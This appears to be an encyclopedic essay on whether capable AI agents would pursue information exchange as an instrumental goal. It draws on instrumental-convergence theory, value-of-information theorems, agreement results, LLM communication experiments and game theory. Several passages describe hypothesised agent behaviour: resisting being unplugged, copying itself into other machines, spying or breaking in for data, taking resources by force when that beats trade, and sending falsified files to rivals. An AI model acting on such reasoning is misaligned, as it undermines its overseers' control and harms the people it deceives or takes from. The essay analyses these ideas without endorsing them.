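# Do sufficiently resourced AI agents pursue communication and information exchange as instrumental goals?

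## What the claim says and what it assumes

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Since the late 2000s, a number of theorists have argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because a few things, such as staying in operation or having more computing power, help with almost any task. An extension of this idea is the claim that once capable agents have all the energy, computing power and money they can use, they will put the efficient exchange of information and ideas high among their goals, both because exchange serves nearly any other goal and because agents that communicate outcompete agents that do not.

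The whole claim seems to have no founding text. Parts of it appear in the literature on instrumental convergence, in a mathematical model of that thesis, and in a short paper on language among learning agents. Judging the claim requires first putting these parts together, and the result is several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

### The standard list of convergent goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. A chess robot might have winning games as a final goal and owning a faster processor as an instrumental one. In this literature, an agent "wants" something if it picks the actions it expects to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

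The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the example of the chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. He argued that the robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, since an unplugged robot wins no games, and that it would break into other machines to copy itself. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The lecture condensed a longer argument from his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in print in 2008. His drives are to improve oneself, behave rationally, protect one's utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes that encodes the agent's goals), keep the measurement of utility accurate, protect oneself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The basic resources are space, time, free energy and matter. His slightly earlier paper, *The Nature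 of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), had a shorter list of efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, and neither list includes communication.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea the form that most later writers use. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, counts an instrumental goal as convergent when reaching it would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He names five:

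- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can still work for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, because an agent whose goals have changed will no longer work for the present ones;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, which means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

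He also objects to the word "drive". He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Communication could likewise be widely useful to AI agents that have little desire to communicate for its own sake.

Communication is also missing from Bostrom's list, but one can argue for it from cognitive enhancement. Bostrom adds that agents will, for similar reasons, value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. The argument then needs only the premises that other agents hold some of this information and that asking them can be easier than finding it out independently. Bostrom qualifies the claim about information, though. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, some of it will never affect the agent's decisions, and an agent with access to reliable expert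 advice may need little knowledge of its own. That last exception supports the case for communication, since an agent that relies on an adviser has good reason to stay in contact with the adviser.

Omohundro instead puts information under resource acquisition, in a later version of his list (*Rational agents have universal drives*, 2013). Right after saying that agents will take what others have by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder, he writes that they will acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". Only trading requires the agent to give anything back, and better sensors involve no other agent at all.

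The blog post *Toy model* shows the same gap in a small grid world. Several agents with different and partly opposed goals push boxes around and can pick up objects, including a crystal ball that lets its holder predict what the others will do. Agents with opposite goals can both find the ball useful. They converge on seeking knowledge about one another, which they can get without communicating.

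The derivation also depends on the premise that advanced AI systems would seek to improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that he cites people who seek self-improvement as evidence for his thesis, but that the many people who don't should count as evidence against it. For the thesis to hold, either advanced AI systems would have to differ in motivation from many people, or those people would have to acquire the drive if raised to the same level of intelligence. The critique considers both possible but finds no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper. If the drive for self-improvement is less universal than he thought, so is any drive for information that derives from it.

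### Trade in a formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, turned the informal argument into mathematics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into *n* regions. At each time step region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent holds a pool of resources that it splits among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. Each action changes the state of the region and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a score for each region,

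*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

and from all the sequences of actions that its resources permit, it picks one with the highest total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under certain conditions, every optimal strategy gathers resources from a region *i* that the agent does not care about, meaning that *U*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Let *u* be the best score the agent could reach across all the other regions without any extra resources. The result holds if some course of action in region *i* yields more resources than it uses, and the surplus makes possible a plan elsewhere that scores above *u*. If the agent does care about the region, but its score there can vary by no more than Δ*u*, the result still holds as long as the plan elsewhere scores above *u* + Δ*u*.

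The worked example is a universe of cells that read 0, 1 or X. The agent earns points for every 1, weighted by region. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which turns the cell into a permanent X, and it can use one unit to flip a cell between 0 and 1. An agent that gives one region a weight of zero will burn all of that region's cells, or all but one, if the other regions start with enough 0s worth flipping.

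Two earlier writers had used trade to argue for a friendlier conclusion. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to reap the gains from trade, and Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation, collaboration and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals. If they were right, information exchange would naturally belong on the list of such goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that trade, in their model, is one of several ways to get resources out of a region, and the agent chooses whichever yields the most. It therefore trades and cooperates only while this yields more than taking resources by force or other means. They accept Waser's point for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but reject it for one that could, for example, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories and meet no effective resistance.

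This follows from assuming that the agent is a maximiser, and the paper contains no separate theorem about trade. The model also has only one agent. Everyone else appears as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions, so reputation and retaliation matter only to the extent that the agent predicts them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model covers settings with many agents only in this limited sense.

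The model is harder to apply to information because its agent knows how every region will respond to every action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this is close to omniscience, and it means nobody can tell the agent anything it doesn't know. One fix is to treat a data set as a resource that unlocks new actions, which the model's very general definition of a resource allows and which is how they treat technology. By the theorem, the agent then has reason to get the data whenever a better plan depends on it, but by whichever action uses the fewest other resources, whether that is asking, buying or breaking in. A proper treatment would need agents with limited knowledge and limited time to think. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave those to future work, but suggest that such agents may have convergent goals of their own, including information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

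### Four claims that run together

Suppose two research agents work for different companies, each looking for a better battery material. Both have more computing power than their searches can use. One, the conductivity agent, has thousands of measurements of how well various materials conduct. The other, the ageing agent, has years of records of how the same materials wear out.

*Agents seek information.* This is the safest of the four claims. It requires an agent to be uncertain about something, and the answer has to be able to change what the agent does. The better decision also has to be worth more than the resources used to find out. The conductivity agent meets all three conditions. It does not know which of its good conductors will last, and the answer would change which one it recommends.

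*They seek it from other agents.* This assumes that another agent has the missing information, that getting it from that agent takes less time or effort than observing or computing it alone, and that the agent seeking it has some reason to believe what it hears. The conductivity agent could run its own ageing tests, but they would take years. It could also copy the records off the other company's server, which would fit Omohundro's argument but would not be exchange in any useful sense.

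The closest thing to a formal version of this claim is in Bill Hibbard's *Societies of Intelligent Agents*, which studies agents that learn from rewards and defines language as a narrow channel through which one agent can raise another's rewards. Hibbard takes the total reward a listener can expect over some period while connected to a speaker, and divides it by the total it could expect if it heard only silence. The speaker is an effective teacher of language when this ratio reaches some fixed number greater than 1. The messages must also be far shorter than the observations they stand for. For example, one sentence warning of a wasps' nest spares the listener a painful experiment. Hibbard applies the same ratio to a whole society by adding up everyone's rewards with language and without. He does not show that the ratio exceeds 1 for any particular society. Even a high ratio would leave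 open whether each speaker has a reason to speak, because total rewards can rise while some members lose.

*They send information.* The ageing agent also needs its own motive to answer, such as payment, an answer in return, or a goal it shares with the agent that asks. Hibbard mentions that a learner may pay its teacher where agents can exchange reward. Shared goals may be more common than they seem. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, an essay that applies Bostrom's thesis to large groups, predicts that agents with different final goals will form coalitions around sub-goals that are useful to most of them. Members of a coalition would have to share a lot of information. In the battery case, the two companies might hope to sell in different markets, and then both would benefit from an exchange. If they are rivals, the ageing agent's best option may be to stay silent or send a falsified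 file.

*They rank exchange above other goals once their material needs are met.* This is the strong claim, and it requires all the others plus a comparison between goals. Omohundro supplies a rule for such comparisons, which he calls the resource balance principle. A rational agent divides its resources so that a little more for any one activity would add as much to expected utility as a little more for any other. An agent that follows this rule has no fixed ranking of activities. It puts more effort into exchange only until the same effort would add as much expected utility elsewhere. "High among its goals" can then only mean that exchange receives a large share of effort before reaching that point. Meeting material needs settles only one of Bostrom's five goals, resource acquisition. Self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement and better technology remain, so exchange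 would still have to compete with staying secure, which is often a reason to keep quiet.

### Sufficiently resourced, and for what

An agent is sufficiently resourced when more energy, computing power or money would do little to help it achieve its goals. Whether an agent has enough therefore depends on what its goals are. A data centre may have plenty of computing power for designing batteries but far too little for simulating a climate.

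It also covers two different situations. In the universe of cells, an agent that has turned every cell it cares about into a 1 has no use for more energy or for messages, because it cannot do any better. The claim about exchange requires an agent that has not reached its goal because it lacks knowledge, such as the conductivity agent. More processors would not help that agent learn how a material ages unless it could simulate the ageing accurately, and then it would no longer need to ask. Abundant computing power therefore weakens the case for exchange where the agent can compute the answer itself, but the case stays strong for facts that only somebody else has observed.

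Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that a powerful agent would ever have enough resources. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about one small volume of space could use extra resources to calculate better ways of running that volume or to build thicker defences around it. Since acquiring more would keep getting easier, it might never stop. But he makes this argument for an agent that has no rivals and can send self-replicating probes to the stars. He acknowledges that agents that can't expand so easily, or that face others of similar power, may find further acquisition not worth the effort. Exchange takes at least two agents, so the claim mostly concerns the cases in which his argument is weakest. In those cases, it makes sense to call an agent sufficiently resourced, though perhaps only until the next useful invention.

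Convergence arguments can only establish that agents want exchange as a means, not that they want it for its own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and he warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity. Developers could build an agent that values conversation for itself, or training could produce one by accident, but we could infer little from that about capable agents in general. The two motives also lead to different behaviour. An agent that values exchange as a means will prefer the shortest message that achieves its purpose, and will stop using the channel when it finds a source that takes fewer resources. Two battery agents of this sort would swap their files and then have no reason to write again until one of them had measured something new.

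## What a message is worth to the agent that receives it

Suppose the ageing agent offered its records to the conductivity agent for free. Decision theorists have a formula for the value of such an offer, and we can use it to work out when a capable agent would want to hear from others.

### The value of information and Good's theorem

An agent has to choose an act *a* without knowing which of several hypotheses *h* is true. It gives each hypothesis a probability *P*(*h*), and each act has a utility *u*(*a*, *h*) that depends on which hypothesis holds. With no further news, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. If it can first receive one of several possible messages *e*, it can move to the updated probabilities *P*(*h* | *e*) and pick after that. The value of information is the difference between what it expects in the two cases:

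*V* = Σₑ *P*(*e*) maxₐ Σₕ *P*(*h* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*) − maxₐ Σₕ *P*(*h*) *u*(*a*, *h*).

In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that *V* is never negative when the message is free. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result but left it unpublished, the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved the theorem independently in 1954. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) covers the proof and its history.

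The proof rewrites both terms using the joint probability *P*(*h*, *e*), which equals *P*(*e*) times *P*(*h* | *e*). The first term becomes Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*). Since adding up *P*(*h*, *e*) over all messages gives *P*(*h*), the second becomes maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*). The terms differ only in the order of adding over messages and maximising. With the message, the agent can pick the best act for each *e*, while without it the agent must pick one act for all of them. The message can't make the agent do worse, because the agent could still pick the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow's *Don’t Look Now* compares this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each American state and so can do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country. *V* is zero if some single act is best whatever the message is, and positive otherwise.

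The theorem depends on assumptions that can easily fail when agents exchange messages. Receiving the message must not use up money or time, or make the agent miss other opportunities. It also must not change anything that affects whether the agent's acts succeed. This assumption fails when a rival notices that the agent has learned something and reacts, which is one way that being informed can hurt an agent. Finally, the agent must update correctly, which for Good means replacing *P*(*h*) with *P*(*h* | *e*) on learning *e* (conditionalisation).

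Ahmed and Salow give an example in which an agent that conditionalises should still refuse to look at a clock before betting on whether its hand is at an odd or even position. The clock has 60 positions and no markings, and an observer can read the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand points at 53, the observer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer favours even, which is wrong. Wherever the hand points, looking makes the observer favour the wrong answer. The example depends on the disputed idea that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they received. Evidence that is merely uncertain does not create this problem. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents that learn nothing for certain and shift their probabilities by a rule due to Richard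 Jeffrey.

A more ordinary danger with messages is misjudging the sender. Good's proof does not require the sender to be honest or well informed. In Ahmed and Salow's example of a racing tip, the listener doesn't have to trust the tipster, and only needs a probability that the horse wins if the tipster backs it and a probability that it wins if he doesn't. A tipster who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the listener knows it. But the theorem is about what the agent expects by its own probabilities, so an agent that trusts a liar will expect to gain from messages that actually lose it money.

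### Why one more opinion can be worth nothing

Suppose two states of the world, A and B, are equally likely. The agent names one of them and earns 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its own signal is right 70% of the time, so it expects to earn 70 by following that signal.

A peer now offers to share its own signal, which is also right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the agent's. The two signals agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. When they agree, the agent's confidence rises from 70% to about 84%, but its choice stays the same. With probability 0.42 the signals conflict and cancel out, leaving A and B equally likely, so the agent may as well stick with its own signal. Its expected payoff is 0.49 × 100 + 0.42 × 50 = 70, the same as before. The message has zero value because it never gives the agent a reason to choose differently.

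With two such peers, the agent can follow the majority of three signals. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the expected payoff rises to 78.4. The whole gain comes from cases in which one peer contradicts the agent and the other breaks the tie. These cases occur 42% of the time, and the tie-breaking signal raises the expected payoff in them from 50 to 70, for an overall gain of 0.42 × 20 = 8.4. An agent that considered only the next message would see no reason to ask either peer, because one peer's signal alone does not raise the expected payoff.

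The same arithmetic covers other kinds of peers:

| What the agent hears besides its own signal | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| One independent peer, right 70% of the time | 70 |
| One independent peer, right 80% of the time | 80 |
| Two independent peers, each right 70% of the time | 78.4 |
| Four independent peers, each right 70% of the time | 83.7 |
| Any number of peers who saw only the agent's own signal | 70 |
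| Two peers who both saw one outside signal, right 70% of the time | 70 |
| Two independent peers that the agent believes are right 70% of the time, but which are right 30% of the time | 38.4 |

Peers that saw the same data as the agent add nothing, however many there are. Two peers that share one outside source count as one, and an agent that mistakes them for independent will be overconfident and may stop asking too soon. The last row shows how much the agent loses by trusting the wrong senders. If it knew how unreliable these peers were, it could reverse their reports and earn 78.4.

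Messages are worth most between agents that differ in data or method, since different methods often make different mistakes on the same data. Two runs of the same model with the same inputs gain little from each other's messages. Even different models may be less independent than they look. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues that found correlated errors across language models, which limits what each extra vote adds. It also cites a study by Choi and colleagues of debates in which every model sees the same question and evidence. Majority voting accounted for most of the improvement, and the discussion added little.

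### Asking, observing or computing

Good's agent listens for free, but a real one has to compare asking with other ways of finding out. In the example, two more independent readings from the agent's own instrument would also raise its payoff to 78.4, so it should ask only if a question reduces the payoff by less than a reading does. Suppose each question reduces the payoff by *c*. The agent can ask one peer, then ask the other only if the first answer conflicts with its own reading, so it expects to lose 1.42*c* for a gain of 8.4. Asking is therefore worthwhile if *c* is below about 5.9. With its own readings, the agent also doesn't have to consider whether it is being lied to.

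An agent can compute an answer instead of asking for it when the answer follows from what it already knows. Under Good's theorem, such answers have no value, because an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every consequence of its evidence. Real agents have not done this, so even two instances with identical inputs can gain by splitting a long computation and swapping results. This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. A sufficiently resourced agent has computing power to spare, though, so it mostly saves time.

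An agent could also run a copy of its peer and question the copy. The copy would have the peer's method but not its observations, unless the agent had those too. The conductivity agent would not learn how a material had held up after six years, however long it ran the ageing agent's software.

### Agreement without pooling

Two agents could benefit from each other's data by sending all of it, but a theorem the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to show that they could send less. It concerns two honest Bayesians (agents that update by conditionalisation) who start from the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. The agents can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing their estimates, without sharing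 their evidence.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that such a conversation can be short, though he had expected its length to be a serious obstacle. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, the two estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much the agents know. For example, getting within a quarter of each other with probability three quarters takes at most 64 messages. The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates, which can never exceed 1 because the estimates lie between 0 and 1. As long as the agents still disagree too much, each message raises this average by more than δε². A message can be as short as two bits, enough to say whether the sender's estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" relative to the estimate of an imaginary onlooker who has heard only the conversation, although the bound then has a much larger constant. *Tractable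 Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends the idea to agents that only name the action they currently prefer, and there too the number of rounds does not grow with the number of quantities at stake.

People rarely meet the assumption of a common prior. Two instances of one model probably come closer to it than two people or two models from different companies do, and if the instances have read different files, they also have information to exchange. Computation is the other difficulty. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate the ideal conversation, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he admits that this isn't practical.

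Agreement is also the wrong goal for agents that want accurate beliefs. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and want to know whether the two bits differ. Each puts the probability at one half, so they agree before either has spoken. They could go on announcing "one half" forever, even though Bob would know the answer if Alice told him her bit.

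Alice's and Bob's bits are complements, meaning that neither is informative alone but together they are. Signals are substitutes when learning one is worth less to an agent that already has the other. Frongillo and colleagues define a strict version, which must hold within every combination of subsets of Alice's and Bob's possible signals. They prove that when this condition holds, agents who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) similarly shows that if *n* agents whose signals are substitutes reach consensus to within ε, the information they have failed to pool is at most *n*ε. Both ε and the missing information are measured as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

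Without such a condition, agents can agree on a very poor decision. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study agents that share a goal but hold different observations. Let *C* be the fewest bits the agents need to reach the best decision. Bedaywi and colleagues construct cases in which the agents agree at once on what to do and earn no more than 2^(−*C*/2), on a scale from −1 to 1. With *C* = 10, that is about 0.03. The agents could instead keep talking until no further round would change their minds, but in some cases this takes far more bits than sending everything they have seen.

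The same paper gives a more positive result for agents that consider more than estimates and verdicts. If some short conversation leads to a good decision, an efficient algorithm can find a conversation that works nearly as well. The length of the conversation it finds doesn't depend on how much the agents have observed, but it grows exponentially with the length of the shortest such conversation. Bedaywi and colleagues show that roughly this much growth is generally unavoidable for perfect decisions unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

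### Language models against the exact answer

These theorems describe ideal reasoners. Chu and Shen gave language-model agents small artificial problems with known exact Bayesian answers. They separate three requirements: the message format must preserve what the joint decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick the relevant evidence (selection), and the receiver must use it correctly (utilisation). They mainly tested two open-weight Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, plus a smaller Gemma model, so the error rates may not carry over to the strongest systems. The limits on what a format can carry apply to any model.

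In one problem, similar to the example above, three agents each have a sensor reading that indicates whether a machine is faulty and is right 70% of the time, and all three see the result of a shared inspection. The agents only need to exchange probabilities, as long as whoever combines them corrects for the inspection, which would otherwise be counted three times. The combined log-odds are the sum of the log-odds from the *n* individual reports, minus *n* − 1 times the log-odds given the shared evidence alone. With the Qwen models' reports, this formula gave the exact joint answer in all 32 cases.

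In another problem like Alice's and Bob's bits, one agent knows what a customer ordered, the other knows the product's specifications, and they must decide whether the two match. Their combined prediction was right in 44 of 60 cases when they exchanged only probabilities, and in all 60 when they sent the specifications themselves. The Qwen models' probabilities were exactly correct, so the 16 errors came from leaving out the specifications. Chu and Shen can also predict the size of such losses, which equals the mutual information between the outcome and the full evidence, given the probability reports. In nine variants of a related task, the larger Qwen model's measured loss differed from this prediction by at most 0.020 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

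To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a service manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another agent the error code to look up. In theory, an agent that has the manual but doesn't know the code must send on the order of one bit per entry. If the other agent asks first, a 64-entry manual takes only six bits for the question and one for the answer. With a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), sending as many entries as would fit gave 74 correct answers out of 100, and asking first gave 100. The advantage depended on a wordy format and disappeared when the researchers packed the whole table into a compact encoding that fitted within the limit. The models were also poor at choosing what to send without knowing the code. Seven entries would have fitted, but the smaller Qwen model sent 2.8 on average and the larger one 4.9, partly because a cautious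 planning guide told them to pick at most five.

Even when the larger Qwen model received the complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when the researchers let it reason for up to 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096. With Gemma, the question never got through in 32 of 50 exchanges, almost always because the agent that held it sent an empty message, and asking first then did slightly worse than sending entries blind. Larger collaborations show a similar shortfall. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test in which groups of models with scattered information reached 30.1% accuracy, against 80.7% for a single model that had all of it. Good's formula therefore gives the value of a message to an ideal reader, and actual readers may get much less out of it.

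Asking first also takes more computation. In the manual task, it cut the messages from 61 tokens to 28 but raised the larger model's total computation from 4,680 tokens to 12,203. This is worthwhile for agents with plenty of computing power and a narrow channel, which are the agents the claim about exchange concerns. An agent short of computing power might prefer to receive the whole table.

### Exchange without text

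Language models compute with numerical vectors rather than words. As a transformer (the design behind most current language models) processes text, it stores vectors in a key-value cache, which it uses to generate each token. To send a text message, the sender has to turn its internal state into words one token at a time, and the receiver has to build a new cache from them. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to skip both steps by passing the cache or other internal vectors directly from one model to another.

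*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) does this with a trained converter that merges the sender's cache into the receiver's, and reports better results and efficiency than text. But as *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) points out, the converter works token by token, so both models must have read the same input. By the reasoning above, a message adds least in that case. *Latent Cache Flow* instead uses a converter that sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. For models with different inputs, it reports a 7.5% gain in F1, a score for overlap with the correct answer, and a 23% gain in exactly correct answers, at 8.5 times the speed of text. It describes its experiments as early. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) also covers receivers that haven't seen the sender's context. Its method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair within the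 Qwen3 family.

Other methods need no training. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) averages the two models' caches, and in one test the receiver began its answer 12.2 times sooner than with text. Replacing the receiver's cache entirely with the sender's worked for only one pair of models, and accuracy fell to about chance for all the others. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins caches end to end, which relies on both agents having the same parameters and encoding word order the same way. Internal states are therefore easiest to pass between copies of one model, but copies have something to exchange only when their inputs differ. Between different models, the sender's cache generally has to be converted or blended with the receiver's to be usable.

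It is less clear that receivers learn more this way. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which internal-state messages matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit in which Zhang and Emu found that overall accuracy doesn't reveal what such a message contributed, so agents can appear to communicate over a channel that carries little information. A receiver might do better only because the merging process changes how it computes. *Draft-KV* (2026) therefore examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache arrives. If any other cache would have led to the same answers, even a fast message was worth nothing by Good's formula.

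## Why an agent would tell others what it knows

Good's formula gives the value of a message to the agent that receives it. The sender already knows the content, so it can gain only from what the receiver does afterwards. The sender also gives up *c*, which includes the time and computing power that go into the message, plus whatever it loses once another agent has the information. For the ageing agent, copying a file takes almost no effort, but it could lose a lot by helping a rival get a better battery, and a hostile receiver might use the file to harm it in worse ways than competing with it.

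Suppose that when one agent sends another a message, the receiver gains *v* = 10 and the sender loses *c* = 2. Together they gain 8, but the sender will stay silent unless it has some other reason to send the message.

### Shared goals, reciprocity and reputation

The simplest reason is that the sender wants the receiver to succeed. An agent that counts another's gains at a fraction *w* of its own will send when *wv* is greater than *c*, which here means when *w* is above 0.2. Two agents with the same final goal have a *w* of 1 and should tell each other almost anything useful. But two instances of the same model can have different goals, as when they work to raise the profits of rival companies.

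Even agents with the same goal can fail to start communicating. Some messages are useful only in combination, like the two peers' signals in the earlier example, so a sender that considers only its own message would have no reason to send it.

Reciprocity can sustain exchange between agents that care nothing for each other. Suppose that in every round each agent learns something new, worth 10 to the other and costing 2 to send. Each shares as long as the other has always shared, and stops for good once the other fails to. An agent that keeps sharing earns *v* − *c* = 8 per round. One that withholds earns 10 in that round, because it still receives a message, and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Sharing is at least as good as withholding when

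(*v* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *v*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/*v*.

With these numbers the threshold is 0.2. The weight δ combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round, so a perfectly patient agent would share even if it had only a one-in-five chance of meeting its partner again. Copying information takes little effort, which favours reciprocity. But if sending a file helps a competitor enough to raise *c* to 8, the threshold rises to 0.8, and if *c* exceeds *v*, no amount of patience is enough.

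The calculation also assumes that each agent notices at once when the other stops sharing. If a false file takes *k* rounds to discover, and making one uses no resources, the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ *c*/*v*. With a delay of five rounds, δ has to be at least 0.72 instead of 0.2.

A known last round is a bigger problem, because neither agent has a reason to share in it. Both can foresee this, which removes the reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the start. The battery agents face this problem if they want to swap files once and never deal with each other again. They could send the files in a hundred small parts so that neither risks much at a time, but if both know which part is last, the same reasoning applies. Even when δ is high enough, the threat makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two agents that each expect the other to stay silent have no reason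 to share.

Reputation can discourage cheating even between partners who will never meet again, because an agent that cheats one partner may lose the trust of others. But someone has to tell the others, and that exchange of information also needs a motive. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that reputation also requires accurate monitoring and patient players. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) add a problem specific to AI in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. An agent that can rewrite its own goals could break a promise and then visibly change itself so that future partners trust it again. Such an agent has less to lose from a bad reputation, so others have less reason to rely on it even when its reputation is good.

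### Influence and cheap talk

A sender can also benefit from a single message to a stranger if it changes what the stranger does. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, makes perhaps the broadest case for this motive. She argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or offer to pay for it. She is answering people who use the ant comparison to suggest that a very powerful AI would have no reason to trade with humanity. Ants could do plenty of useful work, and Grace guesses that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in sugar. People can't get this work by force, since the most they can do by force is kill the ants and take their crumbs. Even a message as simple as "leave the house and we will put honey in the garden" would benefit both sides.

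This partly answers Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent trades only while trade yields more than taking, because some of what others can offer is available only by asking. Grace cautions that ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain, and that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans can, which would leave them less to ask for. Her argument also concerns a narrow kind of communication. Someone who hired ants would send them instructions and offers, but would have no reason to teach them chemistry. The argument supports the idea that capable agents want a channel to anyone useful to them, but it gives them no reason to share most of what they know.

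An agent that shares information to influence others also gives them a reason to doubt it. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver whose action affects them both. The paper proves that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

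For example, suppose the ageing agent knows how durable a material is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the conductivity agent considers every value equally likely. The conductivity agent wants to order an amount *y* that equals the durability *m*, so its loss is (*y* − *m*)². The ageing agent's company sells the material and wants the order to exceed *m* by a bias *b*, so its loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)². If *b* = 0.1, the ageing agent cannot credibly report the exact durability. If the conductivity agent believed its reports, the ageing agent would add 0.1 to each. The conductivity agent would learn to subtract 0.1, the ageing agent would then add 0.2, and soon the conductivity agent could learn nothing from the reports.

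Two vague messages, "low" and "high", can survive. Let *a* be the durability at which the sender switches from one to the other. The receiver answers "low" with the middle of the lower interval, *a*/2, and "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + *a*)/2. A sender exactly at the cut must be indifferent, so the order it wants, *a* + *b*, has to lie halfway between these two answers:

*a* + *b* = ¼ + *a*/2, which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

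With a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the receiver orders 0.15 if it hears "low" and 0.65 if it hears "high". A sender whose material has durability 0.2 would like an order of 0.3. It still truthfully says "low", because the two orders are so far apart that 0.65 would overshoot by 0.35, while 0.15 falls short by only 0.15.

A third message would not work, because the same indifference condition at every cut makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4 here. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cut between the two messages falls to 0 and the sender can convey nothing.

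At a bias of 0.1, the two messages still remove almost two thirds of the receiver's average loss, so a modest conflict of interest leaves communication less precise but still useful. There is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make its messages informative. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that the sender's messages may become less informative when the receiver has an unbiased signal of its own. An agent with enough resources to run its own tests could therefore get vaguer advice from others.

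### Messages the receiver can check

The outcome changes if the sender can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom each began in 1981, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the ageing agent can attach a signed test record to each report and always wants the durability estimate to be as high as possible. If the conductivity agent took silence to mean an average durability of 0.5, every sender with a material above 0.5 would publish its record. The materials without published records would then average 0.25, so senders with materials above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the conductivity agent takes silence to mean the worst possible result.

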